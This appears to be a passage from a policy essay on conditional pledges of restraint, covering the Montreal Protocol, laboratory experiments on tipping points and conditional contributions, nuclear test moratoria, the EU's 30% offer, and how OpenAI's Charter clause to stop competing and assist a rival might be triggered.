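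That makes the ban's effect difficult to measure, since the threat would have gone unused whether it worked or was never needed. Montreal's success also has several other explanations. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, attributes the United States' ready acceptance of Montreal and refusal of Kyoto largely to perceived costs and benefits. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* draws on his work to argue that the expected benefits of protecting the ozone layer exceeded the costs for most countries, and justified action by some influential states even if nobody followed.

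Such a state gains from restraint whatever the others do, so it does not need a conditional promise and is not in a volunteer's dilemma or a game of chicken. The American record partly fits this. The United States banned non-essential uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that it asked the Montreal conference for a 95% cut by the end of the century. But its late attempt to raise the threshold shows that it did not want to bear the cost of further cuts while its competitors carried on as before.

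DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that American companies expected strict domestic rules and preferred international ones that would also bind their foreign competitors. DuPont, the main American manufacturer, joined the call for a treaty. The largest producers of CFCs were also the main inventors of the substitutes, so a worldwide ban created customers for their new products.

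How much of the success was due to cheap substitutes is harder to settle. DeSombre writes that when negotiations began, no substitute was readily apparent and any that emerged was likely to be expensive. The switch eventually cost far less than many had predicted. Barrett accepts that conditions were unusually favourable but argues that the problem looks easy only in hindsight. Both may be right, because a company has more reason to develop a substitute when it knows governments are about to ban the original.

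China and India would not join without technical and financial help, so the prospect of losing trade was evidently not enough for them. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer members' compliance costs. Contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. The fund came too late to explain the treaty's entry into force, but it helps explain why membership grew from 71 states and the EEC in June 1991 to 170 states in September 1999.

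The Montreal cuts also became deeper after 1989, through a procedure separate from the original threshold. Two thirds of the members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member, including those that voted against it. Industrialised members used this procedure to replace the planned 50% cut by 1999 with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 1996. Under Kyoto, by contrast, each new limit needed the consent of the country that had to meet it.

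The entry clause therefore reassured the first large ratifiers but probably contributed little to what followed. Of the other causes, the gains to the United States and its manufacturers best explain why restraint started, and the trade ban and the fund better explain why it spread.

### Testing a tipping point

In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (working paper 2015, journal version 2017), Barrett and Dannenberg tested in the laboratory whether groups would choose a game with a tipping point over an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and whether choosing it would help them do better.

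Players in groups of five decided whether to contribute to a common project. In the dilemma, a contribution cost 5 tokens and earned every member 2, contributor or not. In the tipping game, only contributors shared the gains, as if a trade ban had shut everyone else out. A costlier version charged contributors 7 tokens, to represent the waste that a trade restriction or a compulsory technology can cause. The payoffs, including 5 tokens that everyone received, were:

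| Others who contribute | Dilemma: contribute | Dilemma: refuse | Tipping: contribute | Costlier tipping: contribute | Either tipping game: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

In the dilemma, a player always earns 3 tokens more by refusing to contribute. In the tipping game, a player earns more by contributing once at least two others do, or three in the version where contributing costs more. Everyone refusing is still an equilibrium in both versions of the tipping game, so the players still have to trust one another to get past the tipping point.

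The researchers recruited 300 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and formed 20 groups for each of three treatments. In two of the treatments, the groups voted by simple majority on which game to play. They voted four times and played five rounds after each vote. Everyone could see how the others had voted.

When the tipping game could pay as much as full cooperation in the dilemma, 11 of the 20 groups chose it at the first vote and the other nine switched to it at the second. When it could pay at most 8 tokens instead of 10, all 20 groups started with the dilemma. Ten never left it, and only nine were playing the tipping game at the end. Contributions in the groups that stayed in the dilemma fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the twentieth, while every group that voted for the tipping game reached full contribution.

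Groups that cooperated fairly well in the dilemma were the least likely to leave it, which cost them money in the end. Many players who never left blamed their group rather than the game. In one typical answer, a player recommended the dilemma to future players and wished them more cooperative partners.

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same reluctance in the history of oil pollution at sea. Governments spent more than fifty years trying to limit the oil that tankers discharged. This approach was cheap in theory but hard to monitor. In the 1970s they switched to a design standard that keeps oil separate from ballast water. The new design was more expensive, but ports could easily check for it and turn away old tankers. As more ports did so, old tankers lost value, and virtually all tankers now comply.

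The experiment gives weaker support to the account of Montreal itself. Non-contributors in the experiment got nothing from the others' efforts, whereas a country outside the protocol still benefits from a thicker ozone layer. If non-contributors had received 1 token for each contribution by others, contributing in the cheaper tipping game would have paid only when all four others contributed. At 1.5 tokens, it would never have paid, and the tipping point would have disappeared. The result therefore shows that people can coordinate once exclusion is strong enough, but not that Montreal's trade ban was strong enough.

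Coordination was also less reliable than the voting treatments suggest. In the third treatment, groups had to play both the dilemma and the costlier tipping game before they could vote. Five of the 20 groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game, and none of those five later voted for it. The public votes had apparently signalled intent, and those groups had to play without that signal. Signatures and ratifications may also signal intent among states. If so, an entry-into-force threshold and a trade ban would support each other, with the threshold set high enough to take the members past the tipping point.

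Barrett and Dannenberg became more cautious in a later paper, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019). They concluded that linking trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game with an unreliable outcome. In their new experiment, the link sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how much the players stood to gain from cooperating on trade.

Trade restrictions like Montreal's would be hard to apply to a climate treaty. A customs officer can find out whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but almost every product causes some carbon emissions, and identical products may cause very different amounts. Even Montreal's members dropped a plan to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, because experts thought it impracticable. Barrett adds that broad trade penalties might seem illegitimate and start a trade war. The narrower ban on CFCs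 was also evaded through a thriving black market, which DeSombre regarded as a side effect of how states had carried out the treaty.

### From entry into force to restraint

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept Kyoto's thresholds of 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but measured the share against the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions, so China and other developing countries now counted towards it. It entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after governments adopted it. Ratifying was easy partly because each country chose its own target and had no legal duty to achieve it, so the speed of ratification is weak evidence of how much anyone had agreed to give up. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement remained in force throughout.

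Kyoto was in force but produced little restraint, and states can also hold back without a treaty in force, as they have with nuclear testing. The Montreal Protocol helped limit climate change because the CFCs it controls are greenhouse gases as well as ozone-depleting substances. Barrett cites a calculation that by 2007 it had reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto had aimed to.

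An entry-into-force threshold applies only once. It assures a state that enough others have accepted the same duties when those duties begin, but the duties do not lapse if members later leave or stop complying. For lasting assurance, a state would need a clause that released it whenever the remaining members fell below the threshold. Such a clause might discourage some members from leaving, because each departure would do more harm to the group, but it would also mean that a single departure could release all the remaining members from their duties.

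## Writing the condition when there is no treaty

Suppose two companies each promise, "I will slow down if you do." If both slow down, both have kept their word. If neither does, both have still kept it, because neither condition was met:

| What happens | Has A kept its promise? | Has B kept its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | Yes | Yes |
| Only A slows down | Yes | No |
| Only B slows down | No | Yes |
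| Neither slows down | Yes | Yes |

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) points out that if two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other, their promises don't determine whether they both cooperate or both defect. Promises can also contradict each other. If one player promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both. The same happens if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50. A treaty avoids these problems because its members all sign one text with one threshold. Actors who make separate promises have to word them in a way that avoids these problems.

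### Promises, deeds and who counts

"If you do" can refer to what the other company does or to what it promises. If A waits for B to slow down, A takes little risk, but if B is also waiting, neither can start. If A waits only for B to make a matching promise, both conditions are met as soon as both promises are public, and the companies can start on the same day. But A may then hold back while B breaks its word. A pledge can combine the two conditions. For example, A could pledge to start holding back on 1 June if B has promised the same by then, and to resume if B turns out not to have slowed down.

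The condition must also specify whose restraint counts. Three minor developers could satisfy "if three other developers slow down." A list of named companies prevents that, but gives each company on it a veto. Requiring participants to account for a set share of emissions or computing power is a compromise, with the strengths and weaknesses seen in the Kyoto Protocol.

Even a plain number can be ambiguous. If five companies each promise to pause "if five developers pause," and each counts itself, the promises bind all five. If each means five *others*, nobody has to pause, because each can count only four.

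### The largest group that agrees

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) offer a way to resolve the circularity in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*. Each actor states how many actors, including itself, must hold back for it to do so. The mechanism then binds the largest group that meets every member's requirement. An actor that would hold back regardless answers "one," and an actor that refuses outright can answer "never."

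The mechanism finds the group by starting with all *n* actors and counting how many would accept a group of that size. If fewer than *n* would, it tries *n* − 1, and so on down. Suppose five actors require groups of at least 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5. All of them accept a group of five, so the mechanism binds all five. Restraint by the first three alone, or by nobody, would also satisfy every condition, and the rule resolves this circularity by always choosing the largest group.

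Now suppose the requirements are 2, 3, 3, 5 and "never":

| Group size | Actors who would accept it | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

The mechanism binds the first three actors. The fourth was willing to hold back only if everyone did, so it is not bound because the fifth refused.

Whether the fifth actor gains by refusing depends on the fourth actor's condition. Suppose each actor has 10 points, which it can keep or put into a project that pays each of the five actors 6 points per contribution. If the fourth actor requires five contributors and the fifth refuses, only three contribute, and the fifth keeps its 10 points and receives 18, for a total of 28. If the fifth changed its condition from "never" to 5, all five would contribute and each would receive 30. But if the fourth required only four contributors, the fifth could refuse and end up with 34.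 A strict requirement can therefore deter free riding by making another actor's contribution depend on the potential free rider's. It is also risky, because if all five require five, a single refusal leaves everyone with 10.

The mechanism has many equilibria, including one in which everybody answers "never." Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, argues that repetition can lead actors away from the bad equilibria. Suppose four of the five actors are contributing, and one of the four lowers its requirement from four contributors to three. Nothing changes at first, but another contributor may now be able to stop contributing without ending the project. A careful actor therefore avoids offers that could leave it contributing to a worse outcome than the present one. Reischmann proves that if actors adjust their offers in this way, the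 only stable outcomes are efficient, meaning that no actor could be made better off without making another worse off.

He tested the mechanism in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015) with 195 people at Heidelberg University, using the payoffs above. They played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. Some groups could make conditional offers, while others could only contribute or refuse. In half of the comparison, everyone knew that all five benefited from the project. In the other half, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from it, and only that player knew. Average contribution rates in the last ten rounds, leaving out players who got nothing from the project, were:

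| | Conditional offers | Contribute or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone known to benefit | 93% | 60% |
| Benefits private | 81% | 53% |

Contributions started at similar levels under the two systems, but a gap opened as voluntary contributions declined. When everyone was known to benefit, every group with conditional offers had at least four contributors in each of the last four rounds. With private benefits, contributions under the conditional system collapsed at the end, even more sharply than under the voluntary system. Some players tried to free ride in the last rounds, which made their whole group's contributions fall and lost the free riders money too.

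Only about half of the offers were careful in Reischmann's sense, so his theory predicted groups' final outcomes better than the steps they took to reach them. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) extended the mechanism to contributions of any size. Each actor makes two offers, each to contribute a certain amount if the total reaches a certain level. In their test of this version with full information, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient.

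These results look much better than Barrett's theory of treaties would suggest. In Reischmann's experiment, each contribution took 10 points from the contributor and gave 6 to every player, so Barrett's formula gives a stable coalition of only two. The mechanism can hold four or five together because the computer releases everyone when one of them drops out. Barrett's objection that members would not keep to a high threshold after a refusal applies here too, because governments or companies could lower their requirements at once, while players in the laboratory had to wait until the next round.

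Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose using national laws in place of the computer. In their example, country A passes a law to cut one tonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Countries B, C and D then each pass a law to cut 8 billion tonnes if the world total reaches 30 billion. Together they offer 34 billion, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. If D's parliament rejected its bill, the other three could offer at most 26 billion, and none would have to cut anything.

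A matching offer like A's gives other countries an extra reason to act, because each tonne they cut brings further cuts from A. If a recession led one country to weaken its law, the others' duties would adjust automatically. This makes the arrangement flexible, but it also lets one parliament loosen everybody's limits. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations, but they accept that where the laws are not binding enough, countries would need monitoring and sanctions, as under a treaty.

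### Promises that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studies players who hand their decisions to computer programs. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit the same program, which compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Both players then cooperate. A player who submits anything else can get no more than the payoff from mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation. Neither player therefore gains by switching, even though they play only once.

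This avoids the circle because both programs' texts are fixed before anyone acts, so each program can check the other's text without waiting to see what it does. Kalai and colleagues build the same requirement into their model. A shop's advertisement must give a definite price in response to every advertisement its rival might place, which rules out "we undercut any competitor by $50." They also give the example of a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Flexible lawyers cooperate only with each other, so a flexible lawyer becomes aggressive if the other spouse hires a tough one.

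Tennenholtz extends the idea to any number of players. If one program differs from the rest, the others keep that player's payoff as low as possible. He proves that such programs can sustain any combination of independently chosen actions that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. In the threshold game, if at least two restrainers are needed, an actor facing hostile opponents can guarantee itself only 0. Restraint by all *n* actors gives each *b* − *c*, so programs can sustain it in a group of any size.

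Kalai and colleagues prove a stronger result for two players, who can also use a joint lottery. Suppose only one of two companies needs to make a sacrifice. Each company secretly submits the number 1 or 2. The first company makes the sacrifice if the numbers match, and the second does if they differ. A company that picks its number at random faces a 50% chance whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. A binding promise to respect the draw would settle which company makes the sacrifice, a question that an ordinary assurance contract leaves open.

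However, these theorems show only that cooperation can be an equilibrium, and refusal by everyone is usually one too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the same arrangement requires a high degree of coordination, although they think ordinary conversation would often be enough. Tennenholtz's programs are also fragile, since two that behave identically will defect against each other if their texts differ by even a single character. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call his equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents' code to see how it behaves.

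The results depend on promises that the other side can read and that nobody can break. If A cannot read B's program, A cannot make its own choice depend on B's commitment. If B can override its program after A has committed to cooperate, B does better by defecting, and A has no reason to trust the program. A company's rivals can read its published pledge but not its board's intentions, and the board can usually change its mind.

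### The European Union's 30% offer

In the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (March 2007), the EU's heads of government promised to cut the EU's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to make the cut 30% as part of a global agreement if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately." They did not define either term in the offer or appoint anyone to decide whether the other countries had done enough.

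Governments were supposed to reach the global agreement at the Copenhagen summit in December 2009. They failed to agree on a binding treaty, although countries responsible for about 80% of emissions made pledges of some kind. The following May, the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) said that the conditions were "clearly not met," but that the offer remained EU policy.

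By then, the recession had made the larger cut cheaper. Emissions in 2009 were already about 14% below 1990 levels. In 2008 the Commission had expected the 20% target to cost at least €70 billion in 2020. It now expected a 20% cut to cost €48 billion and a 30% cut €81 billion. The larger cut would cost only €11 billion more than governments had once been prepared to pay for the smaller one, though the Commission warned that businesses now had less money to invest.

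Moving to 30% still required a political decision, and Poland, which generated most of its electricity from coal, resisted. DW's *Poland vetoes EU CO2 targets* reported that in June 2011 Poland had opposed an increase to 30%. In March 2012 it also vetoed the EU's plans for cuts after 2020, arguing that they were too soon when the United States and China had not yet agreed to curb their emissions. *Poland rejects EU money for jobs and energy independence at Environment Council* (2012), by the campaign group Bankwatch, instead described the rejected step as an increase in the 2020 target to 25%. The EU never adopted the 30% target.

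The offer probably gave other countries little reason to act. It depended on all the other developed countries and several developing ones, so no single government could secure the larger European cut by acting alone. The unconditional 20% also left the EU with only ten percentage points to bargain with. Heitzig and colleagues note that any country already acting without conditions has this disadvantage. But a purely conditional offer would have been worse for the climate once the talks failed, because the EU would have had no obligation to make any cut.

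### Two pauses in nuclear testing

Conditional promises by the nuclear powers have led to restraint, though neither of the two early pauses lasted. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. Both went ahead with tests they had already planned. In August, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union did too, starting on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. He was willing to renew the pause each year if the talks made progress towards a system of inspection. Britain made a similar offer.

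The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and tested twice more in the first days of November, after the pause was supposed to have begun. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its promise, but that it would hold back for the time being. If he had applied his condition strictly, the pause might have ended in its first week. Instead, none of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

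The formal American promise not to test lapsed at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but said it would announce any test in advance. In February 1960 France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb. The Soviet Union complained that a Western ally was testing while the Soviets held back. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing Western military threats and the French tests. It exploded a bomb on 1 September, and the United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. The Soviet Union had prepared in secret and carried out more than 50 tests before the end of the year.

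The second pause began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing until the end of the year and offered to extend the pause if the United States stopped too. President Ronald Reagan's administration refused. It argued that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, that the United States could not reliably verify a ban, and that it needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

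Gorbachev nevertheless extended the pause several times, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In December 1986 he announced that Soviet testing would resume after the first American test of the new year. That test took place on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union tested on 26 February.

The Soviet Union had therefore held back alone for almost nineteen months, far longer than a strict policy of matching the other side would have allowed. The United States did not join, and the Soviet Union eventually resumed testing. The pause was still useful, because in 1986 the Soviet authorities let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which showed that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring on its own soil.

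### Drafting the pledge

The trigger in both pauses was easier to recognise than the one in the EU's offer. A large nuclear explosion can be measured from abroad, while governments can argue indefinitely about whether two emissions cuts are comparable. The EU could have set a minimum cut for each group of countries or, as Heitzig and colleagues suggest for conditional laws, a world total. Negotiators often prefer vague terms because they cannot agree on precise ones, but then the others do not know what they must do to secure the promised restraint. OpenAI's Charter is similarly vague, giving only an example of what would oblige the company to assist a rival.

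Someone also has to decide whether the condition has been met. If the party that made the promise is the judge, it can always claim that the others have fallen short. The EU's governments had to agree before its target could rise, so Poland could help block the increase whatever the rest of the world did. An outside judge named in advance would make the decision harder to evade, but the parties will accept one only if they trust its access to the facts. In the 1958 nuclear test-ban talks, inspection divided the negotiators from the start because small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes.

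A deadline gives the other parties a reason to respond. Eisenhower's date in October 1958 coincided with the opening of talks, so each side knew when the other was supposed to stop. The EU kept its offer open after Copenhagen, so governments could delay without losing the chance of a larger European cut. Gorbachev's repeated extensions may have had the same weakness, because the United States could keep testing and expect another extension.

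The exit rule should state who may leave, on what grounds and with how much notice. The Soviet Union gave almost no notice before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and months of secret preparation had put it ahead. A long notice period gives the others time to prepare, so a party gains less from a surprise exit. The grounds for leaving need as much care. An American law of 1992 banned nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. The Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 lifted the legal ban, although they had little bearing on the American arsenal. The United States chose not to resume testing, but a government looking for a way out could have used those tests as an excuse.

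If everyone waits for somebody else, one actor may have to go first, which is what the dispute over whether AI companies should pause alone is about. A time limit makes going first much less risky. Suppose a year's restraint costs half of what success is worth (*c*/*b* = 0.5) and nobody will hold back unless another actor does. An actor that commits to the whole year needs a better than 50% chance that enough others will follow. If it instead holds back for one month and continues only if they join, it risks about a twelfth of the cost, and needs only a better than about 8% chance of reaching a full year's agreement.

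For example, a company might promise not to train a larger model for 30 days from 1 March. The promise would continue for a year if, by 20 March, at least three companies from a published list had made the same promise and given a named inspector access to their computing records. Any company could leave with 60 days' notice, or with ten days' notice if the inspector found that fewer than three of the others were still complying.

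A temporary first move is more convincing if whoever makes it gives something up. Both Soviet pauses began just after a series of tests ended, so the Soviet Union initially gave up little, and the Reagan administration used this as a reason not to respond. An AI company that offered to pause just after training its largest model would invite the same suspicion.

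## The OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing and assist

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published a short statement of principles called the Charter. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI "before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gave as a typical trigger that the project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

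The stop-and-assist clause depends on a rival's progress and character, whereas most conditional pledges depend on other actors' restraint. OpenAI would leave the race and join a competitor, which would reduce the number of racers by one. It would not have to wait for a group to assemble, so the clause avoids the deadlock in which each company waits for another to slow down. But OpenAI would give up its own project even if every other company carried on, which is the risk that an assurance contract removes. The Charter makes that loss easier to accept by counting OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if its work helps somebody else build AGI that benefits everyone.

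### What each phrase leaves open

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious." A rival might test its models thoroughly but have owners whom OpenAI distrusts, or share OpenAI's aims but secure its models poorly. A rival must meet both conditions, so a critic needs to show only that it fails one. "Project" could cover a government programme as well as a company.

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Whether a system meets that definition could depend on whether work is measured by tasks, hours or wages. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI handled the term in its contract with Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2023 version reportedly set the threshold at systems able to earn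 early investors about $100 billion in profit. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The companies appear to have dropped the arrangement in April 2026. OpenAI could evidently agree to a numerical threshold, and later to outside verification, when a partner's money was at stake, but the stop-and-assist clause includes neither.

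"Before we do" could mean before OpenAI itself gets close to building AGI, in which case the promise does not cover a rival that is level with OpenAI. It could also mean before OpenAI has actually built AGI, in which case a rival that is level, or even slightly behind, might qualify.

The suggested trigger is a forecast, and forecasts are hard to check. If one expert gives a project a 45% chance of success within two years and another gives it 55%, OpenAI would have to stop competing only under the second forecast. Even the outcome would not prove either expert right. Several projects could also meet the trigger at once, since one company can build AGI a few months after another, and the clause does not specify which of them OpenAI should help.

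OpenAI also did not say what stopping and assisting would involve. To stop competing, it might have to stop training larger models, or withdraw its products as well. To assist, it might lend the rival staff and computers or hand over its models. The rival would have to accept the help, and competition law might limit what the two could combine.

OpenAI named no judge, so it left all these decisions to itself. The clause also has no penalty, and a rival that OpenAI refused to help would have no contract to enforce.

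If every leading developer made the same promise, all the followers would in theory join the leader, but each would decide for itself whether the leader qualified. If four followers decided independently, and each had a 70% chance of accepting the leader, all four would join only 24% of the time. Each also has a reason to refuse, because a follower that stays out keeps its business and faces fewer competitors. If two companies are close together, each may think it is ahead, so neither would have to stop competing and assist the other.

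### What one fewer racer would gain

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a way to estimate the value of a merger. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

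A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1. The larger *µ* is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. Against this, the team has added *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

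*s* × *e*/*µ* = 1/*n*, and so *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*).

If *µ*/(*e* × *n*) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*). This risk rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. In the last case the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

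| Teams | Know nothing, *µ* = 1 | Know their own capability, *µ* = 1 | Know everyone's, *µ* = 1 | Know their own capability, *µ* = 6 | Know everyone's, *µ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 56% | 42% | 2.1% | 8% |

The exception is the fifth column, where mergers increase the risk. When capability matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The risk is low in all these cases, though, so the exception matters less.

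When *µ* is 1, a single merger among five teams lowers the risk by 4 to 10 percentage points, leaving most of it in place. A merger that reduces three teams to two lowers the risk more, by 7 to 33 points. One company's promise to drop out is therefore most useful when few others are left.

The effect also depends on which team drops out. Suppose everyone knows that the top three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the second team stops, the lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 40%. If the third team stops instead, the risk stays at 60%. But if the third team also gives the leader enough help to raise the leader's capability by 0.1, the risk falls to 40%. If the second team both stops and gives that much help, the risk falls to 20%. In this version of the model, the promise to assist could reduce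 the risk as much as the promise to stop, and it is the only part that helps if OpenAI is not the runner-up.

OpenAI cannot apply its trigger without learning how close a rival is, and in the model such knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Five teams that know nothing face a 60% risk, while four that know everything face 61%, so the disclosure could cancel out the benefit of the merger. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also do harm by getting in the way of the trust that agreements need.

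In the model, every pair of teams also has the same enmity. In practice, OpenAI would presumably mind losing to a value-aligned rival less than losing to others, so the clause applies to the rivalries that are already least hostile. It does not help with two companies, or two governments, that fear each other's success.

### How the promise survived the restructuring

Some people inside OpenAI took the clause seriously. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker report that Amodei, before he left to co-found Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included keeping the clause. OpenAI came closest to merging with a rival in November 2023, when its board discussed a merger with Anthropic just after dismissing Altman. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later answered questions about those talks under oath, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic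 Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. But the talks grew out of a leadership crisis and came to nothing, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI would apply the clause.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, and to end the nonprofit's control of it. The proposal did not mention the Charter, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated changes before agreeing in October 2025 not to object.

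The attorneys general of Delaware and California both obtained terms about the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), announced that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) got the company to promise to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter one of the "key concessions."

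Not For Private Gain agreed that it was important, and understood OpenAI to have renewed its promise to stop and assist. But the group also pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not there. The California memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control, but not before changes to the Charter. It identifies the Charter by its web address, so it is arguable whether OpenAI may edit the text. A San Francisco court hears disputes under the memorandum, so the attorney general could probably sue if OpenAI took the Charter down, but it would be much harder to persuade the court to make OpenAI help a competitor.

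The restructuring did at least give some people duties that might require them to apply the clause. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. They therefore could not refuse to assist a rival merely because it would cost investors money, unless the decision counted as business strategy rather than a safety issue. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, which would achieve part of "stop competing", but the memorandum does not mention any power to order assistance. The two boards are also not very independent of each other. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

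### Has the trigger been met?

By March 2026 critics were arguing that events had already met the trigger. Altman's forecasts give this argument some support. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. That implies a better-than-even chance, but over nearly three years from March 2026 rather than the trigger's two.

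The larger gap in the argument is that a forecast for the whole field does not give the odds for any one company. If AGI within two years were 60% likely, and three companies were equally likely to build it first, each would have only a 20% chance of doing so in that time. The critics also need to identify a company that is ahead of OpenAI and that OpenAI would accept as value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI could dispute either point.

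*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and contains no promise to stop competing with anyone. The nearest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. All the projects would continue, and he sets no condition that would trigger the collaboration. Altman also promises openness about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he does not mention the Charter or explain why its promise to stop competing is missing.

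Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) again named the five new principles as its guide. But the Charter page was still online in August 2026 with the clause intact, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a repeal. The October 2025 terms also still refer to the Charter, and the California memorandum can end only if both sides consent in writing. The promise therefore seems to remain formally in place.

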